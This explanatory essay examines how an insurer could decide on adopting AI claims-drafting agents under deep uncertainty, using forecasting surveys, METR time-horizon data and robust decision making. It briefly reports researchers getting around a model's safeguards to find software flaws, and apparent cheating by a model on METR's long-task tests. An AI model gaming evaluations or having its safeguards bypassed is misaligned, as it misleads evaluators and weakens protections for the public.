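# How organisations can decide on AI adoption under deep uncertainty

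## What makes AI adoption a decision under deep uncertainty

An organisation adopts AI when it hands part of its regular work to an AI system and rearranges the rest to suit. Economists and operations researchers have developed sound methods for decisions about new machinery, but these methods are harder to apply to AI. The systems change so quickly that many studies describe models that suppliers have since replaced, and professional forecasters of AI progress disagree about what the next models will do. Researchers speak of *deep uncertainty* when the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how likely different futures are or how actions lead to outcomes. Several schools of thought offer conflicting advice for such decisions.

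Suppose an insurer is considering whether to have AI agents draft its claims decisions. At present, when a customer reports a loss, an adjuster reads the file, checks it against the policy and decides what to pay. AI agents are programs built on a language model that carry out a job of several steps without a person directing each one. An agent would read the file, look up the policy terms and propose a decision, which an adjuster would then approve, change or reject.

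### What the insurer has to decide

"Should we adopt AI?" is too broad a question to answer, so the insurer has to decide which task to give to AI, whose model to use, how much to redesign the work around it and what to do about the staff.

Buyers and sellers seem to want AI to do different things. Claims leaders want it to take over tasks and leave decisions to people, according to Davis (2026) in *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions*. Some vendors offer more. CLARA Analytics has a product it calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims (Claims Journal, *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches*, 2026). Having AI agents write first drafts falls somewhere between the two. The adjuster formally still decides, but an adjuster who has ninety drafts to clear before lunch, and signs nearly all of them, has in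 effect passed the decision to the agents.

Each supplier comes with its own prices, its own contract and a government that has power over it. The choice of supplier also interacts with how deeply the insurer adopts AI. The insurer could open the agents in a side window and change nothing else, or it could rebuild its claims process around them. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, by Gaurav Tewari of the venture capital firm Omega Venture Partners (2026), describes the one-off cost of full deployment, which covers integration, migration, controls, process redesign and change management and cannot be recovered. Full deployment earns money from the start, but it also builds today's models, vendors and data pipelines into an arrangement that may age quickly and be hard to leave.

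The staff hours that AI saves could lead to fewer jobs, more claims per adjuster or more care per claim. Farmers, a US insurer, reports that AI cut the servicing workload of its human insurance agents by 35% without any cut in roles (Davis, 2026, *How Farmers used AI to free up 16.4 million agent hours*). State Farm, another US insurer, plans to add about 3,000 people, or 10%, to its claims workforce through 2027 (Insurance Journal, 2026, *State Farm to Increase Claims Workforce by 3,000*). The insurer in the example can infer little from either figure. Farmers' figure is the company's own account and concerns servicing rather than claims. State Farm's is a hiring plan, and claims hiring depends on storms and market share as well as software.

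### Risk, uncertainty, deep uncertainty and radical uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He reserved the word *risk* for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past records. Insurers' business depends on risk in this sense. Some questions about AI also involve this kind of risk. Suppose the insurer has run one fixed version of a model over 20,000 windscreen claims, and its adjusters, checking every draft, found a wrong amount in 2% of them. As long as the model and the mix of claims stay the same, the insurer can expect about twenty wrong amounts in the next thousand windscreen claims and budget for them.

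Knight used *uncertainty* for situations where nobody can group similar cases to work out the odds, generally because the situation is too nearly unique. An insurer deciding whether to rebuild its claims department around AI agents faces this kind of uncertainty. It would do so once, with its own files, staff and habits, and there is no record of a thousand similar insurers from which to estimate how likely the change is to be profitable.

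Knight added the qualification that people who face a unique case still turn their opinion into odds, and that if they treat the case in isolation, they act in practice the same way whether or not those odds can be measured. He also thought that errors of judgement tend to cancel out, within narrow limits, when one person makes many judgements. An insurer that makes fifty small decisions about AI might therefore be better placed than one that makes a single large decision, unless all fifty rest on the same guess about the models.

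Deep uncertainty can involve disagreement between the people making a decision. The definition given at the start follows Lempert (2017), *Scenarios Emergent!*, a set of slides by Robert Lempert of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. For example, the insurer's head of technology might expect agents to draft complex injury claims competently within eighteen months, while the head of claims doubts they will do so within five years. Both can name the same possible futures, but neither has data that would compel the other to change their view. They might also agree entirely about the models but disagree about how actions lead to outcomes, such as whether adjusters who only review drafts will catch more mistakes or fewer.

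Deep uncertainty comes in degrees. *Deep Uncertainty*, an encyclopedia entry by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, distinguishes people who can rank futures by likelihood without putting numbers on them from people who can list the futures but cannot rank them. The most extreme case is when people know only that they do not know. The insurer's managers may well agree that moderate progress is more likely than the loss of their supplier's model, even if they cannot give either a probability.

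In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King replace Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty with one between resolvable and radical uncertainty. People can resolve the first kind by looking something up or by using a known probability distribution, as with a roulette wheel or an insurer's actuarial tables. Under radical uncertainty, people often cannot name even the kinds of things that might happen. Kay and King also apply the term to vague and ill-defined problems. A narrower sense is more useful here, in which the possible outcomes cannot all be listed, so probabilities over them have no firm basis.

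Examples of radical uncertainty have to come from the past, because a future event that someone can name is already on the list of possibilities. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, from distributing its two newest models to any foreign national, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no way to comply except by switching the models off for everybody. An insurer listing its supplier risks in 2024 would have thought of bankruptcy and price rises, but probably not of a government order that led a supplier to withdraw its product. Any insurer would list that risk today, so the line between deep and radical uncertainty moves with experience.

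Writers use these terms inconsistently. *Radical Uncertainty and Artificial Intelligence* (Bun, 2023), a commentary on policy in New Zealand, uses the question of when AI will match people at any intellectual task as an example of radical uncertainty. Under the definitions above, the date is deeply uncertain, because people can list the possible years but disagree about their probabilities. The effect of such a system on an insurance company is a better candidate for radical uncertainty.

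*Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2018), from the CRUISSE Network, a research network that the UK research councils set up, criticises the same confusion. It lists expansion into a new technology among the decisions that typically involve radical uncertainty. It advises great caution with methods that look for the optimal choice unless the people concerned can agree on a reliable model of the probabilities, agree that the data are relevant, and agree that the analysis includes the values and variables that matter. The insurer would struggle to meet any of these conditions, because its managers disagree about the pace of progress, its trial data may come from an older model, and the finance director and the adjusters will not put the same value on a lost job. However, the network's advice is one position in the dispute, and the other side could cite Knight's remark about isolated cases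 in reply.

### Three sources of uncertainty

**What models will do.** The *frontier* means the most capable AI models available at a given date. Capability is only part of what matters to a firm, and Tewari treats the future frontier as a single random quantity that also covers cost, reliability and the tools available to the model. An agent that drafts no better than last year's but costs a tenth as much changes the insurer's cost-benefit calculation.

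**Whether the models will work in this organisation.** Tewari's model keeps this apart from outside progress. A firm's gross surplus in one period is

surplus = *A* × *k* × *m*

where *m* is the frontier the firm can use, *k* is the firm's own capability and *A* is the economic importance of the task. Capability here means such things as usable data, an understanding of the workflow, and people who can evaluate what the system produces. Put *A* at £10 million, *k* at 0.3 and *m* at 1, and the surplus is £3 million. A model twice as good raises it to £6 million. So does doubling the firm's own capability with the present model. Tewari's point is that a firm cannot acquire *k* just by waiting for a better *m*.

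The multiplication is an assumption and may not hold. A better model might handle messy files that its predecessor could not, in which case progress outside would make up for weakness inside. But the distinction between outside and inside would remain. Tewari also cites field experiments in which AI improved people's work on some tasks and worsened it on others, and an insurer cannot tell from a supplier's demonstration which effect AI would have on its own claims work. A trial on real claims could easily leave the insurer less certain, since Walker and colleagues note that new knowledge can increase uncertainty by revealing complications that nobody had noticed.

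**Organisations cannot be sure what suppliers, prices and rules will do.** The June episode shows how quickly these can change. Anthropic took down Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, days after their launch. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that by 1 July Fable 5 was back on general release, but Mythos 5 was returning only to a select group of US-based organisations with government approval. OpenAI was also temporarily limiting its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request.

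The damage was probably modest for most customers. Few could have built much on models that were days old, and Fortune noted that Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. A firm that could switch to one of these would have lost some quality but kept its service. An insurer in London that depended on Mythos 5 would have been worse off, because its access was not restored.

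These sources of uncertainty are linked. By Anthropic's account, the government imposed the restriction after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model discover software flaws and potentially exploit them. The model's ability was part of the reason for the restriction. Rapid progress at the frontier may therefore make regulatory problems more likely, and an insurer that plans for each separately could miss the case in which both happen at once.

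### The running case

The insurer can **commit** (deploy fully now), **stage** (run a limited pilot and decide on full deployment later) or **wait** (spend nothing for a year). These options roughly match deploy, pilot and wait in Tewari's model. There is no row for permanent refusal. Tewari points out that waiting, if it costs nothing, is never worse than refusing, because a firm that waits can still decline later.

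The insurer considers four futures. In **Slow**, models improve little over the three years. In **Steady**, they improve moderately, and in **Fast**, rapidly. In **Withdrawn**, the supplier's model becomes unavailable after the insurer has integrated it. The table gives the net gain over the three years in £ million. All figures are invented.

| | Slow | Steady | Fast | Withdrawn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
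| **Commit** | −6 | 4 | 12 | −8 |
| **Stage** | −1 | 3 | 8 | −1 |
| **Wait** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Commit loses £6 million in Slow because the insurer has paid for a full integration and the drafts save too little of the adjusters' time to recover the cost. It loses more in Withdrawn because the savings stop while the bills for the integration remain. Stage can lose at most £1 million, the cost of an abandoned pilot. Wait still gains something in Steady and Fast because the insurer can deploy after a year, with two of the three years left.

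Commit has the highest figure in Steady and Fast, and Wait has the highest in Slow and Withdrawn. Stage comes second in every column. The gap between the best and worst results is £20 million for Commit, £9 million for Stage and £4 million for Wait. The methods differ in which of these facts they take into account and how much weight they give each one.

Each kind of uncertainty affects a different part of the table. When the head of technology and the head of claims argue about the pace of progress, they disagree about how much weight each column deserves. Doubt about whether agents suit this department affects the entries, because an insurer with poor data would not make £12 million in Fast. Radical uncertainty concerns futures that nobody has thought to include as columns. The table also simplifies by treating the futures as mutually exclusive, although a supplier could lose its model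 during rapid progress.

### Where each approach begins

To maximise expected value, the insurer would use the best forecasts it can get to put a probability on each of the four futures, then weight each plan's gains and losses by those probabilities and compare the averages. In robust decision making, the insurer first picks a plan, say Commit, and searches for the futures in which that plan fails. Lempert calls this running the analysis "backwards". On the real-options view, the insurer should first separate the spending it could never recover from the spending it could, then ask what it would learn by holding back the irrecoverable spending. Advocates of staged adoption with exits want the insurer to write down, before any pilot starts, the observable results that would make it scale up, pause or withdraw.

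People who rely on narrative judgement would set the table aside at first. Kay and King advise always asking "What is going on here?", as summarised in Next Big Idea Club's *Radical Uncertainty*. The insurer's claims team could do something similar with a pre-mortem, in which members first assume that the deployment has already failed and then write down why.

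## Using forecasts to maximise expected value

Comparing plans by expected value requires a probability for each future, but the insurer's head of technology and head of claims cannot agree on these probabilities. Advocates of this method think the two managers should estimate them anyway.

### Why state odds when experts disagree

One reason is that the insurer will act on some probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage proved that people whose preferences obey certain rules of consistency behave as if they had given every event a probability and were maximising expected utility, where utility measures how much an outcome matters to the person choosing. Under one of these rules, the sure-thing principle, a manager who would prefer Stage to Commit whether or not a new regulation passes should prefer Stage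 before knowing the outcome. A finance director who signs off full deployment is acting as though rapid progress is fairly likely, even if they refuse to say how likely, and colleagues could challenge that assumption more easily if it were a number.

Savage's theorem is about consistency, and a manager can be consistent but badly wrong. The case for trusting stated odds comes mostly from research on forecasters, much of it by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that specialists who predicted political events seldom beat simple extrapolation from past trends. He and his colleagues later entered a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency and found a small group, now known as *superforecasters*, who did much better. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of them earned the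 title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of the tournament, and cites evidence that the group stayed accurate for several years.

Researchers could identify these people only because everyone had given numbers. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The same measure can be used to compare people with software. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as of October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs that comparison, has since announced that several AI models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this because the human scores all come from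 one exercise in 2024. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services.

Averaging is the other attraction. Suppose one forecaster gives Fast a 25% chance and another gives it 50%. If Fast arrives, their Brier scores are 0.563 and 0.250, for an average of 0.406. An insurer that had used the midpoint, 37.5%, would have scored 0.391. If Fast does not arrive, the forecasters average 0.156 and the midpoint scores 0.141. The improvement is the same in both cases, about 0.016, and this is no accident:

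score of the average forecast = average score of the forecasters − variance of their forecasts

The more the forecasters disagree, the more the insurer gains by averaging their forecasts instead of picking one at random. The average does not beat the better of the two forecasts, but nobody knows in advance which one that will be. Averaging also does not remove an error that all the forecasters share.

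### Break-even points in the running case

Take only the Slow and Fast columns of the insurer's table, and let *p* be the probability of Fast. The expected values, in £ million, are

- Commit: −6(1 − *p*) + 12*p* = −6 + 18*p*
- Stage: −1(1 − *p*) + 8*p* = −1 + 9*p*
- Wait: 0(1 − *p*) + 4*p* = 4*p*

A *break-even probability* is the probability *p* of a future at which two options have equal expected value. Stage and Wait break even where −1 + 9*p* = 4*p*, which gives *p* = 0.20. Commit and Stage break even where −6 + 18*p* = −1 + 9*p*, which gives *p* = 5/9, or about 0.56. So Wait has the highest expected value when *p* is below 20%, Stage when it is between 20% and about 56%, and Commit when it is above that.

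| Chance of Fast | Commit | Stage | Wait | Best plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10% | −4.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 | Wait |
| 25% | −1.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 | Stage |
| 50% | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | Stage |
| 60% | 4.8 | 4.4 | 2.4 | Commit |

Disagreement between forecasters matters to the choice of plan only when their probabilities fall on opposite sides of a break-even point. Forecasters who put the probability of Fast at 25% and 50% should both recommend Stage, so the insurer could spend months trying to settle their disagreement without changing its decision. Forecasters at 50% and 60% are much closer together but recommend different plans.

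Even then, the loss may be small. If the true chance of Fast is 60% and the insurer chooses Stage, it gives up £0.4 million of expected value. At 90%, it would give up £3.1 million. The insurer's managers therefore don't need to agree on a precise figure. They could ask each forecaster whether the chance of Fast is clearly below 20%, clearly above 56%, or somewhere in between.

The break-even points depend on the entries in the table. Suppose the head of claims accepts that models may improve rapidly but thinks the department would gain half as much as the table assumes, so that the Fast column reads 6, 4 and 2. Stage is then best between 33% and 71%. With the original entries, the forecasters at 25% and 50% both recommended Stage, so their disagreement about pace did not affect the decision. With the lower gains, the forecaster at 25% would recommend Wait, while the one at 50% would still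 recommend Stage.

The calculation also gives equal weight to each pound lost and each pound gained. That is reasonable for a large insurer, but a small one that a £6 million loss would cripple should use Savage's utilities instead of pounds, which would raise the probability it needs before choosing Commit. Advocates of robust decision making go further and judge plans by regret or similar measures instead of averages.

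### How far forecasters differ

Karger, Tetlock and colleagues surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. Respondents assigned probabilities to three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030, whether or not organisations had adopted it. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical work, including paralegal and clerical work.

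On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Superforecasters expected slightly slower progress, giving 45.0% to slow and 12.6% to rapid. Forecasts varied far more within each group than between groups. Among the AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, the middle half of the probabilities for slow progress ranged from 16.5% to 60%.

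If the insurer put the economists' averages into its Slow, Steady and Fast columns, Stage would be worth £2.2 million, Commit £1.3 million and Wait £1.0 million. With the superforecasters' averages, Stage would still come first, at £1.8 million. This is a crude use of the survey, because its scenarios cover robots and novels as well as office work and run to 2030 rather than for three years. The respondents may also be unrepresentative, since the researchers invited 4,866 experts and about 3% finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. Reweighting the economists by experience and region made little difference to the results, but it could not correct for any unusual interest in AI among those who finished.

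Karger and colleagues found that the experts they surveyed disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. When told to assume rapid progress, the median economist forecast US growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert forecast 5.3%. This finding about a national economy may not apply to a claims department. If it does, the insurer's managers should spend less time debating the probability of Fast and more time debating whether Fast would bring in £12 million.

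The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Its first survey, in 2025, used very similar scenarios. Critics objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, and that respondents who expected less could not say so. A co-author of the survey replied that respondents had to choose the *best match*, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

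The critics' other, more serious objection was that the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would pick each scenario at the end of 2030, but reported the answers as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A respondent who is sure that 23% of the panel will pick "rapid" could think rapid progress very unlikely. Another might give the same answer because they see a 23% chance that the whole panel will pick it. An insurer that read both answers as *p* = 0.23 would choose Stage, although on the first respondent's view it should choose Wait. The author at first defended this presentation, but the institute later changed the wording in its report and in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

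In the panel's eighth wave, from April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most mental work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. People often quote the 2050 date without the condition, but combining the two answers gives only about a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050.

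Laboratory leaders have given much earlier dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that what he calls "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026, though it could also take much longer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a white paper, likewise reports that the panel's experts expected much less progress than the laboratories' leaders did.

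Definitions explain part of the gap. Legg meant a machine that can do the kinds of mental task that people typically can. LEAP's system must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A forecaster could consistently expect Legg's machine by 2028 and LEAP's much later. Amodei's forecast is harder to reconcile with the panel's dates, because he meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He was giving an early possibility, not a median, but the panel's experts put only a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier, even assuming AGI arrives this century. Laboratory leaders see models before they are released, but they also raise money on the strength of such predictions.

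The panel's answers may also be out of date. The experts gave them six months before a November assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

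These dates don't settle the insurer's choice, since agents could draft claims decisions well before any system met LEAP's definition. A narrower forecast would help more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert in the ninth wave, from May and June 2026, gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. The June order against Anthropic came two days after that survey closed. It did not count as such a restriction, because the models were already on sale, but it could still have put an insurer in the Withdrawn column. If the insurer gave Withdrawn a 10% chance and divided the other 90% between Slow and Fast, it would prefer Commit to Stage only if Fast had more than 64% of that remainder, rather than 56%.

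### How the forecasts have turned out

LEAP's experts have also made forecasts that nobody has to wait decades to check. One concerns METR's *time horizon*, which expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs for it. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals to attempt a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and uses the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

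chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b* log *t*))

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, and *a* and *b* are the values that best fit the curve to that agent. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% time horizon is the shorter value at which it gives 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as the forum user tdko noted in *tdko's Shortform*.

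A three-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for three hours or do any three-hour job. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them. Failures are also concentrated in particular tasks. Of those between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An insurer might similarly find that an agent handles some types of claim reliably and fails on others almost every time.

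When the eighth LEAP wave opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. In under three weeks, the longest horizon had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by December.

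On 20 November, METR released an updated version with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Headline figures like this usually refer to the 50% horizon. If this one does, and if the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as it was for GPT-5, the 80% horizon would be about seven hours, twice the LEAP forecast.

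The panel had underestimated AI progress before. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming benchmark would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader pointed out that 33% meant solving five of fifteen problems, so a couple of lucky answers would have changed the score a lot. But the institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. Specialists in AI forecasting have made the same mistake. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, then deciding by early March that this was much too conservative.

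Averaging cannot remove errors that all fall in the same direction. An insurer might reasonably raise the experts' probability of Fast, and a rise from 50% to 60% would change its choice from Stage to Commit. Before raising the probability, the insurer should check how well the benchmark measures what it cares about.

Time horizon estimates are uncertain. METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if it counted apparent cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success (*METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, eWeek, 2026). The trend is more certain than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human completion times could shift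 the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Tenfold increases in the horizon also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A larger problem for the insurer is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September with estimates from work inside AI companies. The extrapolation was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. The exact ratios mean little because the 26.7 hours was not measured, but other tests also suggest that it overstates what models can do in real work. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's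 tasks, and none met its standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some of the insurer's work, such as checking a claim against a policy limit, resembles METR's original tasks, but deciding whether a claimant is exaggerating an injury does not.

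The insurer has reason to raise the probability of Fast because of the forecasters' record, and to lower the gains in the Fast column because of the evidence from real work. If it raised the probability from 50% to 60% and halved the gains, it would choose Stage again.

### What an average can hide

Suppose the head of technology gives Fast an 80% chance, because AI now does much of the research that improves AI. The head of claims gives it 10%, expecting progress to stall once suppliers run out of tasks that a computer can mark. Their average is 45%, which favours Stage. But the head of technology would choose Commit and the head of claims would choose Wait, so the insurer would follow a plan that neither supports, based on an average that doesn't reflect either person's reasons.

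Something similar happened in another LEAP wave. The median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the institute's benchmark of human forecasting by 2028, earlier than the other groups expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many of those who gave early dates thought the benchmark favoured AI and that the milestone would mean little. The median alone would have made them seem more enthusiastic about AI than they were.

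A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence comes in, would reply that the insurer should also assign probabilities to the managers' reasons. Suppose it gives each manager's theory a 50% chance of being right. The probability of Fast is still 45%, but the insurer now knows what evidence to look for, which it would not if both managers had said 45% for the same reason. Say a big improvement in the supplier's next model is 90% likely on the technology head's theory and 30% likely on the claims head's. If the improvement comes, the probability of the technology head's theory rises to 75% and that of Fast to about 63%, which favours Commit. If it does not, they fall to 12.5% and about 19%, which narrowly favours Wait.

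There is a little evidence that this works with real forecasters. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times faster by 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians moved to 20.5% and 18%. The two groups also disagreed about whether extreme social effects would follow, and supposing that progress had sped up did not close that gap. With eighteen participants, these results are only suggestive, but they fit Karger and colleagues' finding that experts disagree more about AI's effects than about its pace. Disagreement about effects is also harder for the insurer to resolve, because it can learn from the next model release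 how fast AI is improving, but not what AI would do for a claims department. The method also works only if someone has already thought of the right theories, which is one reason Kay and King reject probabilities for such decisions.

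## Robust decision making: testing a plan against many futures

Managers can use *robust decision making* (RDM), which researchers at RAND developed around 2000, before they agree on the probability of rapid progress. The insurer would identify the futures in which a plan fails, then ask whether those futures are likely enough to matter. It would look for a *robust option*, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, even if it is the best option in few of them.

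In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) contrast robust decision making with "predict-then-act", in which analysts make a best estimate of the future and then look for the best plan given that estimate. They accept that predict-then-act works well when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, they think it tends to lead to gridlock, because people argue over projections instead of solutions, or to overconfidence, because people adopt a plan that suits only the future they predicted.

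### From a plan to its weak points

An RDM analysis starts with four lists. *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* (Eker and Kwakkel, 2018) describes them as the uncertainties, the options, the relationships that connect these to results, and the measures of success. The insurer's uncertainties include how quickly the agents' error rate falls, what a wrong payment costs and whether the supplier keeps selling its model. Its options are Commit, Stage and Wait. The relationships are the calculations that convert error rates and staff hours into pounds. The measures might be net gain and the number of complaints. The insurer can keep these separate if the finance director and the adjusters would weight them differently.

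A computer model then calculates how each option would do in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertainties. Lempert and colleagues use the model only to trace assumptions to their consequences, so it doesn't have to predict anything. Analysts look for what the bad results have in common. The managers decide whether to accept that weakness, pay to reduce it or design another plan, and the analysts test any new plan against the same futures.

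RAND tested the 2005 plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, against 200 simulated futures. The plan relied on a large expansion of groundwater and recycled water and took no account of climate change. The agency counted a future as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate. Lempert and colleagues report that the plan failed in about 120 of the futures. Three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and they did serious damage only in combination: much less rain, less of that rain reaching the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected.

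The analysts then tested changes to the plan. In one version, the agency kept the same early investments but checked every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and took corrective action once the gap passed a preset threshold (a *trigger*). This reduced the number of failures to about 30. Adding every early investment under consideration would have removed nearly all the failures, but that package was the hardest to carry out. The agency chose the regular checks plus some extra recycling and storage, which left 25 failures.

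Most of the improvement came from the promise to check and correct, which cost little at the start. The simulation assumed that managers would keep that promise for 25 years. An insurer that adds "and we will stop if it goes badly" to its plan for Commit would get a similar improvement in its analysis, but it should ask who would actually stop it.

### Scenario discovery

Nobody can find the pattern in a thousand simulated futures by reading through them. *Scenario discovery* is a computer search for a simple rule that describes where a plan fails. Suppose the insurer simulates Commit in 1,000 futures and loses money in 200. The search might produce this rule: Commit fails when the agents' error rate falls by less than 10% a year and the average wrong payment costs more than £600. If 180 futures fit the rule and 150 of those are failures, then

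coverage = failures that fit the rule / all failures = 150 / 200 = 75%

density = failures that fit the rule / all futures that fit the rule = 150 / 180 = 83%

Commit also fails in 50 of the 820 futures that don't fit the rule, or about 6%. The managers could therefore concentrate on accuracy and the cost of errors, and leave the rest for later.

A stricter rule usually has higher density and lower coverage. If the insurer added a third condition, that claims volumes also fall, perhaps only 110 futures would fit, 105 of them failures. Density would rise to 95%, but coverage would drop to about 53%. There is no single best rule, because the analyst has to balance density and coverage while keeping the rule short enough for people to remember and discuss.

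Real rules tend to be less accurate than this invented one. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes a study of Californian water supply with 24 possible strategies and 16 uncertain factors. The analysts chose two rules that together used only three of the factors and covered 75% of the failures. The rules had densities of 63% and 61%, so the plan did well enough in more than a third of the futures that fitted each rule. The estimates were also rough, because the analysts had spread only 500 simulated futures over 16 dimensions. They accepted these flaws to get rules that decision makers could understand.

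A density of 83% means that Commit fails in 83% of the simulated futures where accuracy improves slowly and errors are expensive. Because the analysts chose which futures to simulate, this is not the probability that Commit will fail under those conditions. A rule found for Commit may not apply to Stage, which may fail for other reasons, so the insurer would have to repeat the search for each plan.

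### Choosing without probabilities

Once the insurer knows where each plan is weak, it still has to choose one. RDM's developers have been reluctant to say how. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical assessment of the method, notes their statement that "RDM does not determine the best strategy". Analysts can borrow from several older decision rules that don't need stated probabilities, but these rules give different answers when applied to the insurer's table.

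**Maximin** compares only the worst result of each option. Commit could lose £8 million and Stage £1 million, while Wait loses nothing, so the insurer would choose Wait.

**Equal weights** treats every future as equally likely. Stage averages £2.25 million, Wait £1.25 million and Commit £0.5 million, so the insurer would choose Stage.

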